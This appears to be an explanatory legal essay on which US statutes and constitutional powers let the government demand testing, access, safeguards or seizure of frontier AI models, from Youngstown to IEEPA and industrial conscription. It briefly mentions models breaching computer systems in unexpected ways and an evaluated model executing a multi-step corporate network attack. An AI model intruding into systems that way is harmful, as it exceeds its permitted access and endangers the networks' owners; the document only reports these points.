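# Legal authority for governments to mandate safety measures or access to frontier AI systems

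## What governments may demand of AI developers, and where the power comes from

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these systems. Since 2023 the United States government has sought test results, early access and changes to what models will refuse to do. In one case it sought an end to foreign access, which led the developer to switch off its newest models. Some of these were requests, which officials can make without legal authority and companies can turn down. To give a private company an order, however, an American official needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and Congress has passed no statute on how companies build or release frontier AI. Officials who want to compel a developer therefore rely on older laws, most of which Congress wrote with factories, shortages, exports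 or war in mind.

### Six demands

Government "access" to AI, or "control" over it, can refer to at least six different demands, and a law that supports one may not support another.

The lightest demand a government can make is for information. In 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from developers of powerful models. The reports were to cover how the models were trained, who held their weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who has them run the model), and how the models did in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, traces this requirement to the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply,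 and finds that reporting had begun by late January 2024. Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term.

Testing access goes further because it lets government staff evaluate the model itself, usually before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. All five agreements are voluntary. The Commerce Department office that does the testing has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

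Operational access means the government uses the model for its own work. The Pentagon bought this access in the summer of 2025 through contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 it threatened to compel access from Anthropic. A senior defense official told the Washington Post that unless the company accepted the department's terms by a Friday deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act and use Anthropic's technology with or without its agreement (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

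But Anthropic was already supplying its model, Claude, for classified work. What it would not do was drop two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, where Hegseth wanted use for all "lawful" purposes (KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) sets out both positions). So the quarrel was really about safeguards, meaning limits on what a model will do, whether a developer trains them in, places them around the model or writes them into the contract. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Associated Press, for *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), that no administration had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Even if he is right, a power to buy Claude ahead of other customers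 could exist without any power to rewrite it. (The deadline ended with neither. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Ahmed reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut Anthropic off unless it drops AI guardrails* (2026).)

Officials may also want developers to add safeguards. Six companies have signed a non-binding accord with the White House. In December 2026 they agreed to set up internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, with minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates.

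The one clear case of suspension followed Anthropic's June 2026 release of Fable 5, a public version of a model it had held back as too dangerous. Within days, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to it, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone, although the order covered only foreign nationals.

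The heaviest demand a government could make is for a developer's model weights, or for its data centers and offices. So far, this has only been discussed for AI. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Alex Karp, the head of the defense contractor Palantir, has warned the industry that it is inviting nationalization. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has thought about the possibility but says it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory." The precedent available to lawyers is from 1952, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills and lost in the Supreme Court.

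Governments can put considerable pressure on developers without issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers whom the government approved one by one, after two White House offices asked it to and the Commerce Secretary pressed Altman in person. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's approach "de facto" licensing and points out that it has not published the framework. As long as the developer complies, the government does not have to name a legal basis and the developer does not sue, so the question of authority stays open. Others may still sue, and SAN reports that a company that lost access to Anthropic's models has done so.

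### Who may command a developer

Congress has the broadest authority, although it has only the powers the Constitution lists, three of which matter most here. It may regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, and it is hard to see how a model sold nationwide could fall outside that power; the policy writer Dean Ball calls frontier development "clearly interstate commerce". Its war powers, which include raising and supporting armies, let it arrange military supply, by compulsion if necessary. Its spending power lets it attach conditions to federal money, so that a company takes on duties in return for a contract or grant. Congress has not used these powers directly on frontier AI. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ball's remark and the complaint that prompted it, from Representative Lori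 Trahan, that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong.

An agency has only the powers that statutes give it. The President has powers from statutes and a few from Article II of the Constitution, chiefly command of the armed forces and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He runs the executive branch, so he can tell agencies what to test, what to publish and (within the procurement laws) what to stop buying. An executive order of that kind is an instruction to his own staff, and it binds a company only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it to.

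Unlike Congress, states don't need an enumerated power to legislate. They hold the police power, a general authority to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The federal Constitution limits what states can do, and valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, answered that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that none of the main federal attempts to override them so far has been a statute. Butler is an advocate, but this narrow point is well founded,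 since the President can send lawyers to argue that a state law conflicts with federal law but cannot repeal it himself.

### The steel seizure case

The leading authority on what a President may do to private industry without Congress is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (opinions available on FindLaw). In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their union could not agree on a new contract. Federal mediators and the Wage Stabilization Board both failed to settle the dispute. On April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the strike was to begin, President Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman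 reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action either time.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge granted them an injunction on April 30, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and ruled six to three on June 2 that the seizure was unlawful.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave him that power. Two statutes let the President take property under certain conditions, one by seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders and the other, the Defense Production Act, by condemnation. But the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and its lawyers described the condemnation procedure as "much too cumbersome,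 involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also considered seizure as a way to settle strikes in 1947, and had voted it down. Black held that the Constitution did not authorize the order either, because the President's command of the armed forces does not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, and his duty to execute the laws does not let him make them. To Black, Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules and authorized an official to write more of them.

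Justice Robert Jackson joined that opinion and wrote one of his own, which later courts have leaned on more. In his view presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted the cases roughly into three:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress and the President may share authority, and where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
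3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He keeps only whatever constitutional power remains once that of Congress has been subtracted, and courts should look hard at the claim.

Truman had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. He also could not argue that Congress had been silent, because it had passed three sets of rules for situations like this one and he had used none of them. The seizure therefore fell where a President's power is weakest, and Jackson found no legal basis for it.

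The scope of the case is less settled than its fame suggests. Each of the five justices who joined Black also wrote separately, and according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for such a seizure. The three dissenters thought the military and economic emergency justified it. Douglas also argued that only Congress can authorize a taking, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes and only Congress can raise the money. His argument bears on any future demand for weights or data centers.

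### Emergency powers and standing powers

The national emergency Truman proclaimed in December 1950 was still in force in April 1952, and his order opened by citing it. This did not help him, because declaring an emergency does not by itself expand a President's powers. It activates particular statutes that Congress has written to depend on a declaration. Jackson described these as authorities that "lie dormant in normal times" and noted that the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine of them in 1939. He preferred this system to inherent presidential power because people could read the statute to learn its limits and their own rights. He also suspected that the framers had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

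An emergency power is one that a President may use only after declaring an emergency, or when there is war or the threat of it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which Presidents base most sanctions, grants such powers, as does the part of the Communications Act that covers control of communications facilities in a crisis. Without a proclamation, an order under either law has no legal basis, however dangerous the model is.

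The government can use a standing power without first declaring an emergency. Export controls are standing powers, which is how the Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within days of its release. So are conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection authority. The Defense Production Act is also a standing power, although news reports often describe it as an emergency law. It can be invoked for "national defense", a phrase that Congress has widened several times, and Presidents have used it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities and, in 2022, to speed up baby formula production. Some critics of Biden's reporting rule objected that AI was not a national emergency, but the Institute for Law & AI memorandum calls that objection legally dubious.

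The absence of a declared emergency therefore rules out a few broad statutes, but it settles less than people on either side tend to assume. Whether the remaining statutes apply depends on whether their wording covers the specific demand, so the differences between the six demands matter. A statute about collecting information from industry, for example, is a natural fit for a reporting rule but an awkward one for an order to retrain a model.

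### An order to test that cites no statute

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made government review mandatory. The version Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no specific statute as its authority and cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Its wording stays within what that phrase can support. It says that cabinet secretaries "shall" act, but that developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A separate clause says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

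If the order said "shall" instead of "would be able to", the President could not claim the authorization of Congress unless his lawyers later found a statute that granted it. They could look for one after the order was issued, because a court will ask whether the power exists, not only whether the order mentions it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examines the most likely statutes, including the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, and finds that none gives a sound basis for compulsory vetting.

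If Congress proves to have been silent, the government's best argument is that silence combined with the urgency of events. To show urgency, it could cite the finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The government would add that a month of testing is a much smaller imposition than the seizure of a steel mill. But even in Jackson's "zone of twilight," a President needs some constitutional power of his own. The obvious one is military command, which Jackson said deserved no indulgence when a President turns it inward on a lawful economic dispute. Black's reasoning is even worse for the order, because he objected to a President making rules of conduct, and a standing duty on a whole industry to submit its products before sale looks more like legislation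 than Truman's seizure did.

Challengers would also argue that Congress has already passed laws on gathering information from industry and controlling exports, each with limits, and that a President who seeks the same result without those limits is doing what Truman did. This seems to be their weaker argument, because in 1947 Congress considered and rejected the tool that Truman later used, but it has not voted down compulsory testing of AI models. The order most likely falls in the middle category and most likely fails there, though a court could decide differently about a short, specific command issued during an actual attack.

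If the President does name a statute, the developer has to argue about what it means, and much depends on how far the judge defers to the government's reading. Specialists already disagree about the most plausible candidate, the Defense Production Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI memorandum, the Act's information-gathering section could in theory justify a broad range of efforts to track AI development. Ball and Frazier read the same section as a power to inspect books, records and property for weak points in supply chains, and doubt that it extends to the model.

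## Powers that need a declared emergency or a war

Two emergency statutes matter most for AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets him close or take over communications facilities.

### Declaring an emergency and ending one

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President declares an emergency by issuing a proclamation, sending it to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. He must also specify the provisions of law under which he and his officials will act, and the proclamation has no legal effect until he does, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. He can specify them in the proclamation or in a later executive order.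 The June 2026 order on AI testing named no statute, and an emergency order with the same omission would not activate any emergency powers.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, which Presidents usually do. The oldest one still in force dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property, and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its latest renewal as November 2025. Roughly fifty are in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48, and another count, from July 2025, gives 51. Presidents now declare emergencies more often than they used to. Trump declared 13 in his first term and had declared eight in his second by the time of WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, compared with 11 for Biden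 in four years and 12 for Obama in eight.

Congress can end an emergency, but it has trouble doing so against a President's wishes. Under the original Act, the two houses could do it without his signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, and Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs, that the only real check is therefore a majority large enough to override the veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, through a statute that President Biden signed (CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces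 the text).

### What IEEPA covers

IEEPA was the sole or primary authority for 65 of 71 declared emergencies, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. To use it, the President must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The President must then declare an emergency over that threat. The powers may be used only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.

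Some AI dangers easily meet the foreign-source test, such as a foreign military renting American computers to train a hacking model, or a foreign spy service trying to steal a developer's weights. The test less clearly covers a model that an American company trains at home and that proves dangerous in the hands of Americans. The President's lawyers would probably argue that the danger is foreign because hackers abroad would also misuse the model. Judges might accept that, since they rarely question such findings. But any resulting orders would still have to address the foreign part of the problem.

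Once the emergency exists, the President may investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit eleven kinds of dealing, including acquiring, using, transferring, importing and exporting. That makes 99 combinations, by Justice Elena Kagan's count in the tariff case. The President can act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so he can set up a licensing system as well as a ban. The powers to "direct and compel" sometimes let him order a company to do something, not only to stop doing something.

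However, all 99 powers apply only to "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Customers in Germany who pay for access to a model have an interest in the service they buy, as do Chinese firms that rent American chips through the cloud. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips, with its own data and for its own use, appears to be handling property that belongs to nobody abroad.

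The government could argue that a developer's foreign investors give it the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. Many developers have such investors, and the phrase "any interest" is broad. But shareholders do not ordinarily own a company's servers or its model weights. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would reach almost every large company in America, turning a law about foreign property into a general power over industry.

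Congress also left out the power to take ownership of property. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in the tariff case that Congress did not carry into IEEPA the language in a 1941 amendment to the older Trading with the Enemy Act that had let the President seize foreign-owned property and use it for the country's benefit. Since 2001 IEEPA has allowed confiscation, but only from foreigners who took part in armed hostilities or an attack on the United States. Neither law's power to confiscate covers an American developer's model weights, because they are not foreign-owned.

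IEEPA also bars the President from using it to regulate personal communications or the exchange of information and "informational materials", a category that includes films, photographs and publications. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, largely because the app's users share such material. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, nobody knows whether model weights qualify. A developer would argue that weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The government would answer that no one reads weights, which only tell a machine what to do. The developer may have a better argument for exempting an ordinary chatbot subscription, which sends text and pictures across the border, than for exempting weights, although losing the weights would be far more serious.

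The government's attempt to apply IEEPA to AI concerned foreign cloud customers. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on an emergency that Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would require American companies that rent out computing power to verify who their foreign customers are, make sure that foreign resellers do the same, and report any deal that could let a foreigner train a powerful model useful for cyberattacks. Each duty concerns a transaction with a foreigner and responds to the threat Obama had named. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, not IEEPA, to require American developers to report on their own training runs.

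### The tariff ruling

Shortly after returning to office, Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and another over trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to both. The drug tariffs began at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. The "reciprocal" tariffs, aimed at the deficits, were at least 10 percent on every trading partner and higher for dozens of them. Trump changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued in two cases. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

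The government had relied on two words from the list, "regulate" and "importation". Roberts, writing for all six justices in the majority, answered that a power to regulate is not a power to tax. The government could not name one statute in which "regulate" includes taxing, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's nearly fifty years.

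The six disagreed over whether they needed more than that. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. They also refused to exempt tariffs on foreign affairs grounds, because the tariff power belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text in context was enough. Jackson added that the committee reports from 1941 and 1977 describe a power to freeze and control foreign property and give no indication of a power to tax.

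Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs were a familiar way to regulate imports when Congress passed IEEPA, because a court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge under the same wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs cases.

Only three justices used the major questions doctrine to strike down the tariffs, and it may not have changed any votes. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that Kagan's reasons were essentially the same as Roberts's, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided any IEEPA issue differently without the doctrine. That seems right. It matters for AI because a government lawyer who persuades the Court that an order is too small to be a "major question"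 still has to show that the statute's text grants the power to issue it.

### An IEEPA order to an AI company

An order to stop serving customers in a particular country should still be allowed under this reasoning. Kagan described the other 98 combinations as ways to put penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce, and cutting off a foreign customer is plainly one of those. Roberts gave two past examples, a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process. A ban on selling a hacking-capable model to a hostile state would be much like the second, unless the developer qualified for the informational materials exemption.

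The President probably also has some power over foreign models entering the American market. Kagan thought "regulate" and "importation" naturally cover limits on the quantity or quality of foreign goods, such as quotas and quarantines. Requiring a foreign model to pass a safety test before Americans can buy access resembles a quality limit, if a court treats an online service as an import. The majority declined to set out how far the power to regulate imports extends. But all six justices in the majority held that IEEPA contains no power to raise revenue, so the President cannot use it to impose a levy on foreign models or take a government share of what an American developer earns abroad.

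An order requiring an American developer to test a model before releasing it at home, or to retrain it, would face a different problem from the tariffs. The tariffs failed because Congress did not include taxing among the powers listed in IEEPA. A President might be able to "direct and compel" testing or retraining, but there is no foreign property to which that power could apply. None of the past uses of IEEPA that the justices discussed resembles such an order either. The dissent might not help the government much, because Kavanaugh's argument against restricting the President was about foreign affairs, and a rule on what an American company may sell to Americans is hard to classify that way.

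For the same reason, IEEPA would not authorize an order to remove safeguards. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the buyer, the seller and the product were all American, so a declaration under IEEPA would not have given Hegseth the power to compel the sale or rewrite its terms.

The government's best route is less direct. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that officials could attach safety conditions to foreign transactions, so that an American developer would have to pass an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Developers generally build one model for all markets, so a condition on foreign sales could work almost like a domestic rule. The Fable 5 order, which rested on export controls, had that effect by accident when Anthropic cut off its American users too.

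How far such a condition can go depends on its purpose. A test of whether foreign users could get a model to help them break into power stations deals directly with a foreign threat. If the government also required the developer to give the Pentagon an unrestricted version before selling in Europe, a court would have good reason to see that requirement as a disguised domestic order, because it doesn't deal directly with a foreign threat. A developer could also escape the condition by giving up its foreign customers.

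### Radio, wire and data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) has separate rules for radio and wire communication. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or any "other national emergency", the President can suspend the rules for radio stations and certain devices, close them, or let a government department use them. He has similar powers over wire facilities, including the power to remove their equipment, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The wire powers end at most six months after the war or threat does. In both cases, the government must pay the owners just compensation.

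A declared AI emergency could therefore activate only the radio power. That power covers stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* raises the possibility that this includes most computers and data centers, since electronic equipment emits radiation in that range. If so, the President could close or seize those running AI systems able to help with navigation. The memorandum describes such a use as unlikely and completely unprecedented.

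Even that may be too broad. Congress added the language on devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy aircraft could steer by American radio signals. The language most naturally means that the device's own emissions must be useful for navigation. The stray radiation from a rack of servers would not guide anyone from five miles away, even if the servers ran an AI model that could plan a route.

The wire power fits AI somewhat better. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes the facilities and services incidental to sending them. A model service receives a question over a cable and sends back an answer, so the government could argue that the data center is one of those facilities. The developer would reply that customers pay for the computing, and that the transmission is incidental to it. On the government's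 reading, every business with a website runs a wire facility. The developer's reply seems stronger when the government wants to regulate training, which need not involve sending anything to a customer.

In wartime the President may not need to show that a data center is a wire facility. The fiber lines that connect it to its customers are wire facilities on any reading, and he could take a model offline by closing them, though that would not stop a training run inside the data center. If a court accepted that the data center itself counts, the government's power to "use or control" it would come closer to operational access than anything in IEEPA. But the power covers stations, apparatus and equipment, and a court would have to adopt a still broader reading to let the government make engineers change what a model refuses to do.

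### Declaring an AI emergency

Getting an AI emergency declared would be easy. The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", and Presidents have declared emergencies over trade deficits and energy supply. The tariff ruling did not narrow that discretion, because the majority ruled on what IEEPA allows and did not disturb the two declarations at issue. The evidence for an AI emergency would be at least as strong as the evidence for some existing ones. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum describes a risk that models could help terrorists or hostile states acquire biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that threat is foreign enough for IEEPA. A President can also sign a proclamation in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a law.

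Advocates of AI regulation had identified IEEPA as an option before the tariff ruling. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a chapter in a larger report on what agencies could do about AI, lists it among the tools a President could use without new legislation, but warns that each proposal needs more vetting before anyone acts on it.

Declaring an emergency gives a President no new power by itself, as Truman found in the steel case. The powers come from what The Preamble calls a "buffet" of other laws, which the Brennan Center for Justice has catalogued and which cover matters as unrelated to AI as dumping garbage at sea. A President who wants to order pre-release testing needs one of these statutes to allow it, and the two that people most often propose for AI do not authorize such an order for a domestic developer.

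The tariff case is the best evidence for this objection. Trump followed the procedure, declared two emergencies and named his statute, but he lost because the statute did not authorize tariffs. A President who declared an AI emergency and ordered domestic testing would be in the same position.

The objection has much less force for foreign customers, cloud rentals and imported models, because IEEPA does give the President powers over these once he declares an emergency. Even then, he may not need a new declaration. The 2015 cyber emergency already covers hacking from abroad, which was the premise of Biden's cloud rule. A new declaration would matter for foreign threats that no existing emergency describes, such as biological weapons designed with the help of a model. It could stay in force for decades, and a later President could base quite different orders on it without returning to Congress,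 as long as he tied them to the same threat.

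## Conscription and the seizure of industry

Neither of the two emergency statutes would let a President take an AI model from the American company that built it. But Congress has granted powers of that kind before, in the same laws that drafted soldiers, and one of those powers is still in force and requires no declared emergency. The draft is also the basis for a broader argument that if the government can order a citizen to fight and perhaps die, it can order a company to hand over code.

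### Drafting soldiers

The modern draft dates from the First World War. Too few men had volunteered for the Army, and after a six-week debate in the spring of 1917, Congress gave President Wilson the power to conscript men through 4,000 local civilian boards, as Murphy recounts in *Selective Service Act 40 Stat. 76 (1917)*. Men convicted of refusing to register appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled against them unanimously in January 1918 in the Selective Draft Law Cases.

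Chief Justice Edward White found the power to draft in the clauses of the Constitution that let Congress declare war and raise armies. He reasoned that an army is made of people, and that a power to raise one would be no power at all if it depended on each citizen's consent. The men challenging the draft had also argued that compulsory service was the "involuntary servitude" that the Thirteenth Amendment abolished after the Civil War. White thought this argument was "refuted by its mere statement".

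White was writing about a war that Congress had declared, so he did not settle whether Congress could draft men in peacetime. Congress first did so in September 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. U.S. Congress' *Selective Training and Service Act* (1940) opens with a declaration that in a free society the obligations of military training "should be shared generally". That law lapsed in 1947, and Congress passed another peacetime draft law in June 1948. The Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021) traces today's Military Selective Service Act to the 1948 law. Lower courts upheld peacetime conscription, but the Supreme Court never directly decided the question. Justice William Douglas wanted the Court to consider it in 1968, when draftees were fighting an undeclared war in Vietnam, but his colleagues declined.

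The Military Selective Service Act still exists, but Congress barred inductions under it after July 1, 1973, except for men whose earlier deferments had run out. The President cannot lift that bar by declaring an emergency and would need a new act of Congress to resume the draft.

Registration is a separate duty that has applied continuously since July 1980. Only men have to register, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of women in Rostker v. Goldberg (1981). The Selective Service System inducted nobody in 2025, but at the end of that year 14.9 million men between 18 and 26 were registered, or 78.7 percent of those eligible, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026).

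Congress has ordered the Selective Service System to start registering men automatically, using data from other federal agencies. In its *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), the agency promised to have this running by December 2026. It sent proposed rules to the White House in March 2026 but withdrew them on July 23 without explanation. In November, El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month* reported that the agency had not replaced the proposal, that the legal deadline still applied, and that men still had to register themselves. Automatic registration would make a future draft quicker to run, but it would not authorize one.

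### Drafting factories

In the summer of 1940, some senators objected to a bill that conscripted young men and left business alone. Richard Russell and John Overton proposed an amendment to let the government take over plants whose owners refused defense work, and a version of it became section 9 of the 1940 Act. Even in peacetime, the President could place a compulsory order through the War or Navy Department with any company for products of a kind it made or could make. The company had to fill that order before any others. If it refused, the government could take possession of the plant, and the executive responsible could face up to three years in prison.

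The best-known seizure of the period before Pearl Harbor took place in June 1941 at North American Aviation in Inglewood, California, which built military aircraft. Its workers went on strike while federal mediators were still working on the dispute, and Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to reopen the plant. He relied on his general powers as President and Commander in Chief, not on section 9. Truman's lawyers later treated this as a precedent for seizing the steel mills. Robert Jackson had defended the 1941 seizure as Attorney General, but he rejected the comparison when he was a Supreme Court justice. He pointed out that North American was under direct contract to the government, its plant was full of government property, its owners had all but consented, and Congress had already approved the seizure of plants that refused defense orders.

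Section 9 was written for companies that defied the government, but most wartime stoppages came from strikes. In 1943, after a series of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The Act let the President seize any plant, mine or facility equipped for "the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war if a labor dispute threatened its output. This power would expire six months after the fighting ended.

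Roosevelt stretched the seizure power furthest against Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company that had refused to follow the War Labor Board's orders on its union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The government returned the business within weeks, then seized Ward properties in several cities that December and asked a federal court to confirm that the seizures were legal. The judge ruled that they were not, because a company that sells goods does not produce them. An appeals court reversed him two to one, reading "production" in the statute broadly enough to cover distribution. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Army had returned the properties, and the Court threw out the judgment as moot. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet would raise the same kind of question about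 whether it counts as a producer.

In United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp. (1942), Justice Black wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress can draft men for battle, and that its power to draft businesses to support them "can be no less". The Court nonetheless held the government to very generous shipbuilding contracts from the First World War, because Congress had not passed a law to limit the profits.

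In Lichter v. United States (1948), the Supreme Court upheld the Renegotiation Act of 1942, which let officials reopen war contracts and recover profits they judged excessive. Contractors had argued that this took their property and that Congress had given officials too little guidance about what "excessive" meant. The Court said the power to equip the armed forces was as clear as the power to conscript for them. Justice Harold Burton compared the contractor's sacrifice of profits in total war with the drafted soldier's sacrifice of comfort, security and life. The decision is the closest the Court has come to approving the conscription of industry. But it concerned the recovery, under a detailed statute, of money that contractors had earned from the government during a declared war, and it did not involve an order to make anything.

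### The 1948 power to place compulsory orders

Ten days after *Lichter*, Truman signed the Selective Service Act of 1948. Section 18 of the Act revived the power to place compulsory orders. It was one of the statutes whose conditions Truman did not meet when he later seized the steel mills. It is still law, codified at 50 U.S.C. 3816 under the heading *Utilization of industry*.

Section 18 applies in peacetime, because the President only has to determine that prompt delivery of the goods is in the interest of national security. The original text also required him to consult the National Security Resources Board, but a 1953 reorganization abolished the Board and that requirement. Congress amended the section in November 1973, four months after inductions ended, and again in 1990, which weakens any argument by a developer that the power ended with the draft. The first President Bush delegated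 authority to place orders under section 18 in January 1991, about a week before American planes began bombing Iraq.

An order can go to any individual or company operating a "plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce the goods or that the President finds could readily convert to producing them. The recipient must give the order whatever priority the President prescribes and fill it on time. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. The President may also take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it if the company refuses the order, misses the deadline, delivers the wrong kind or quality of goods, or holds out over the price. The government must pay for the goods and pay rent for any plant it takes.

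A data center easily qualifies as a "facility", and a large AI developer is the sort of company that can fill a large order. Three other conditions are harder for the government to meet.

Section 18 covers only goods whose procurement Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the former Atomic Energy Commission. A model for the Pentagon's classified networks could qualify if Congress has authorized the purchase, but a model that the Commerce Department wants to test before public release could not, because the armed forces would not use it.

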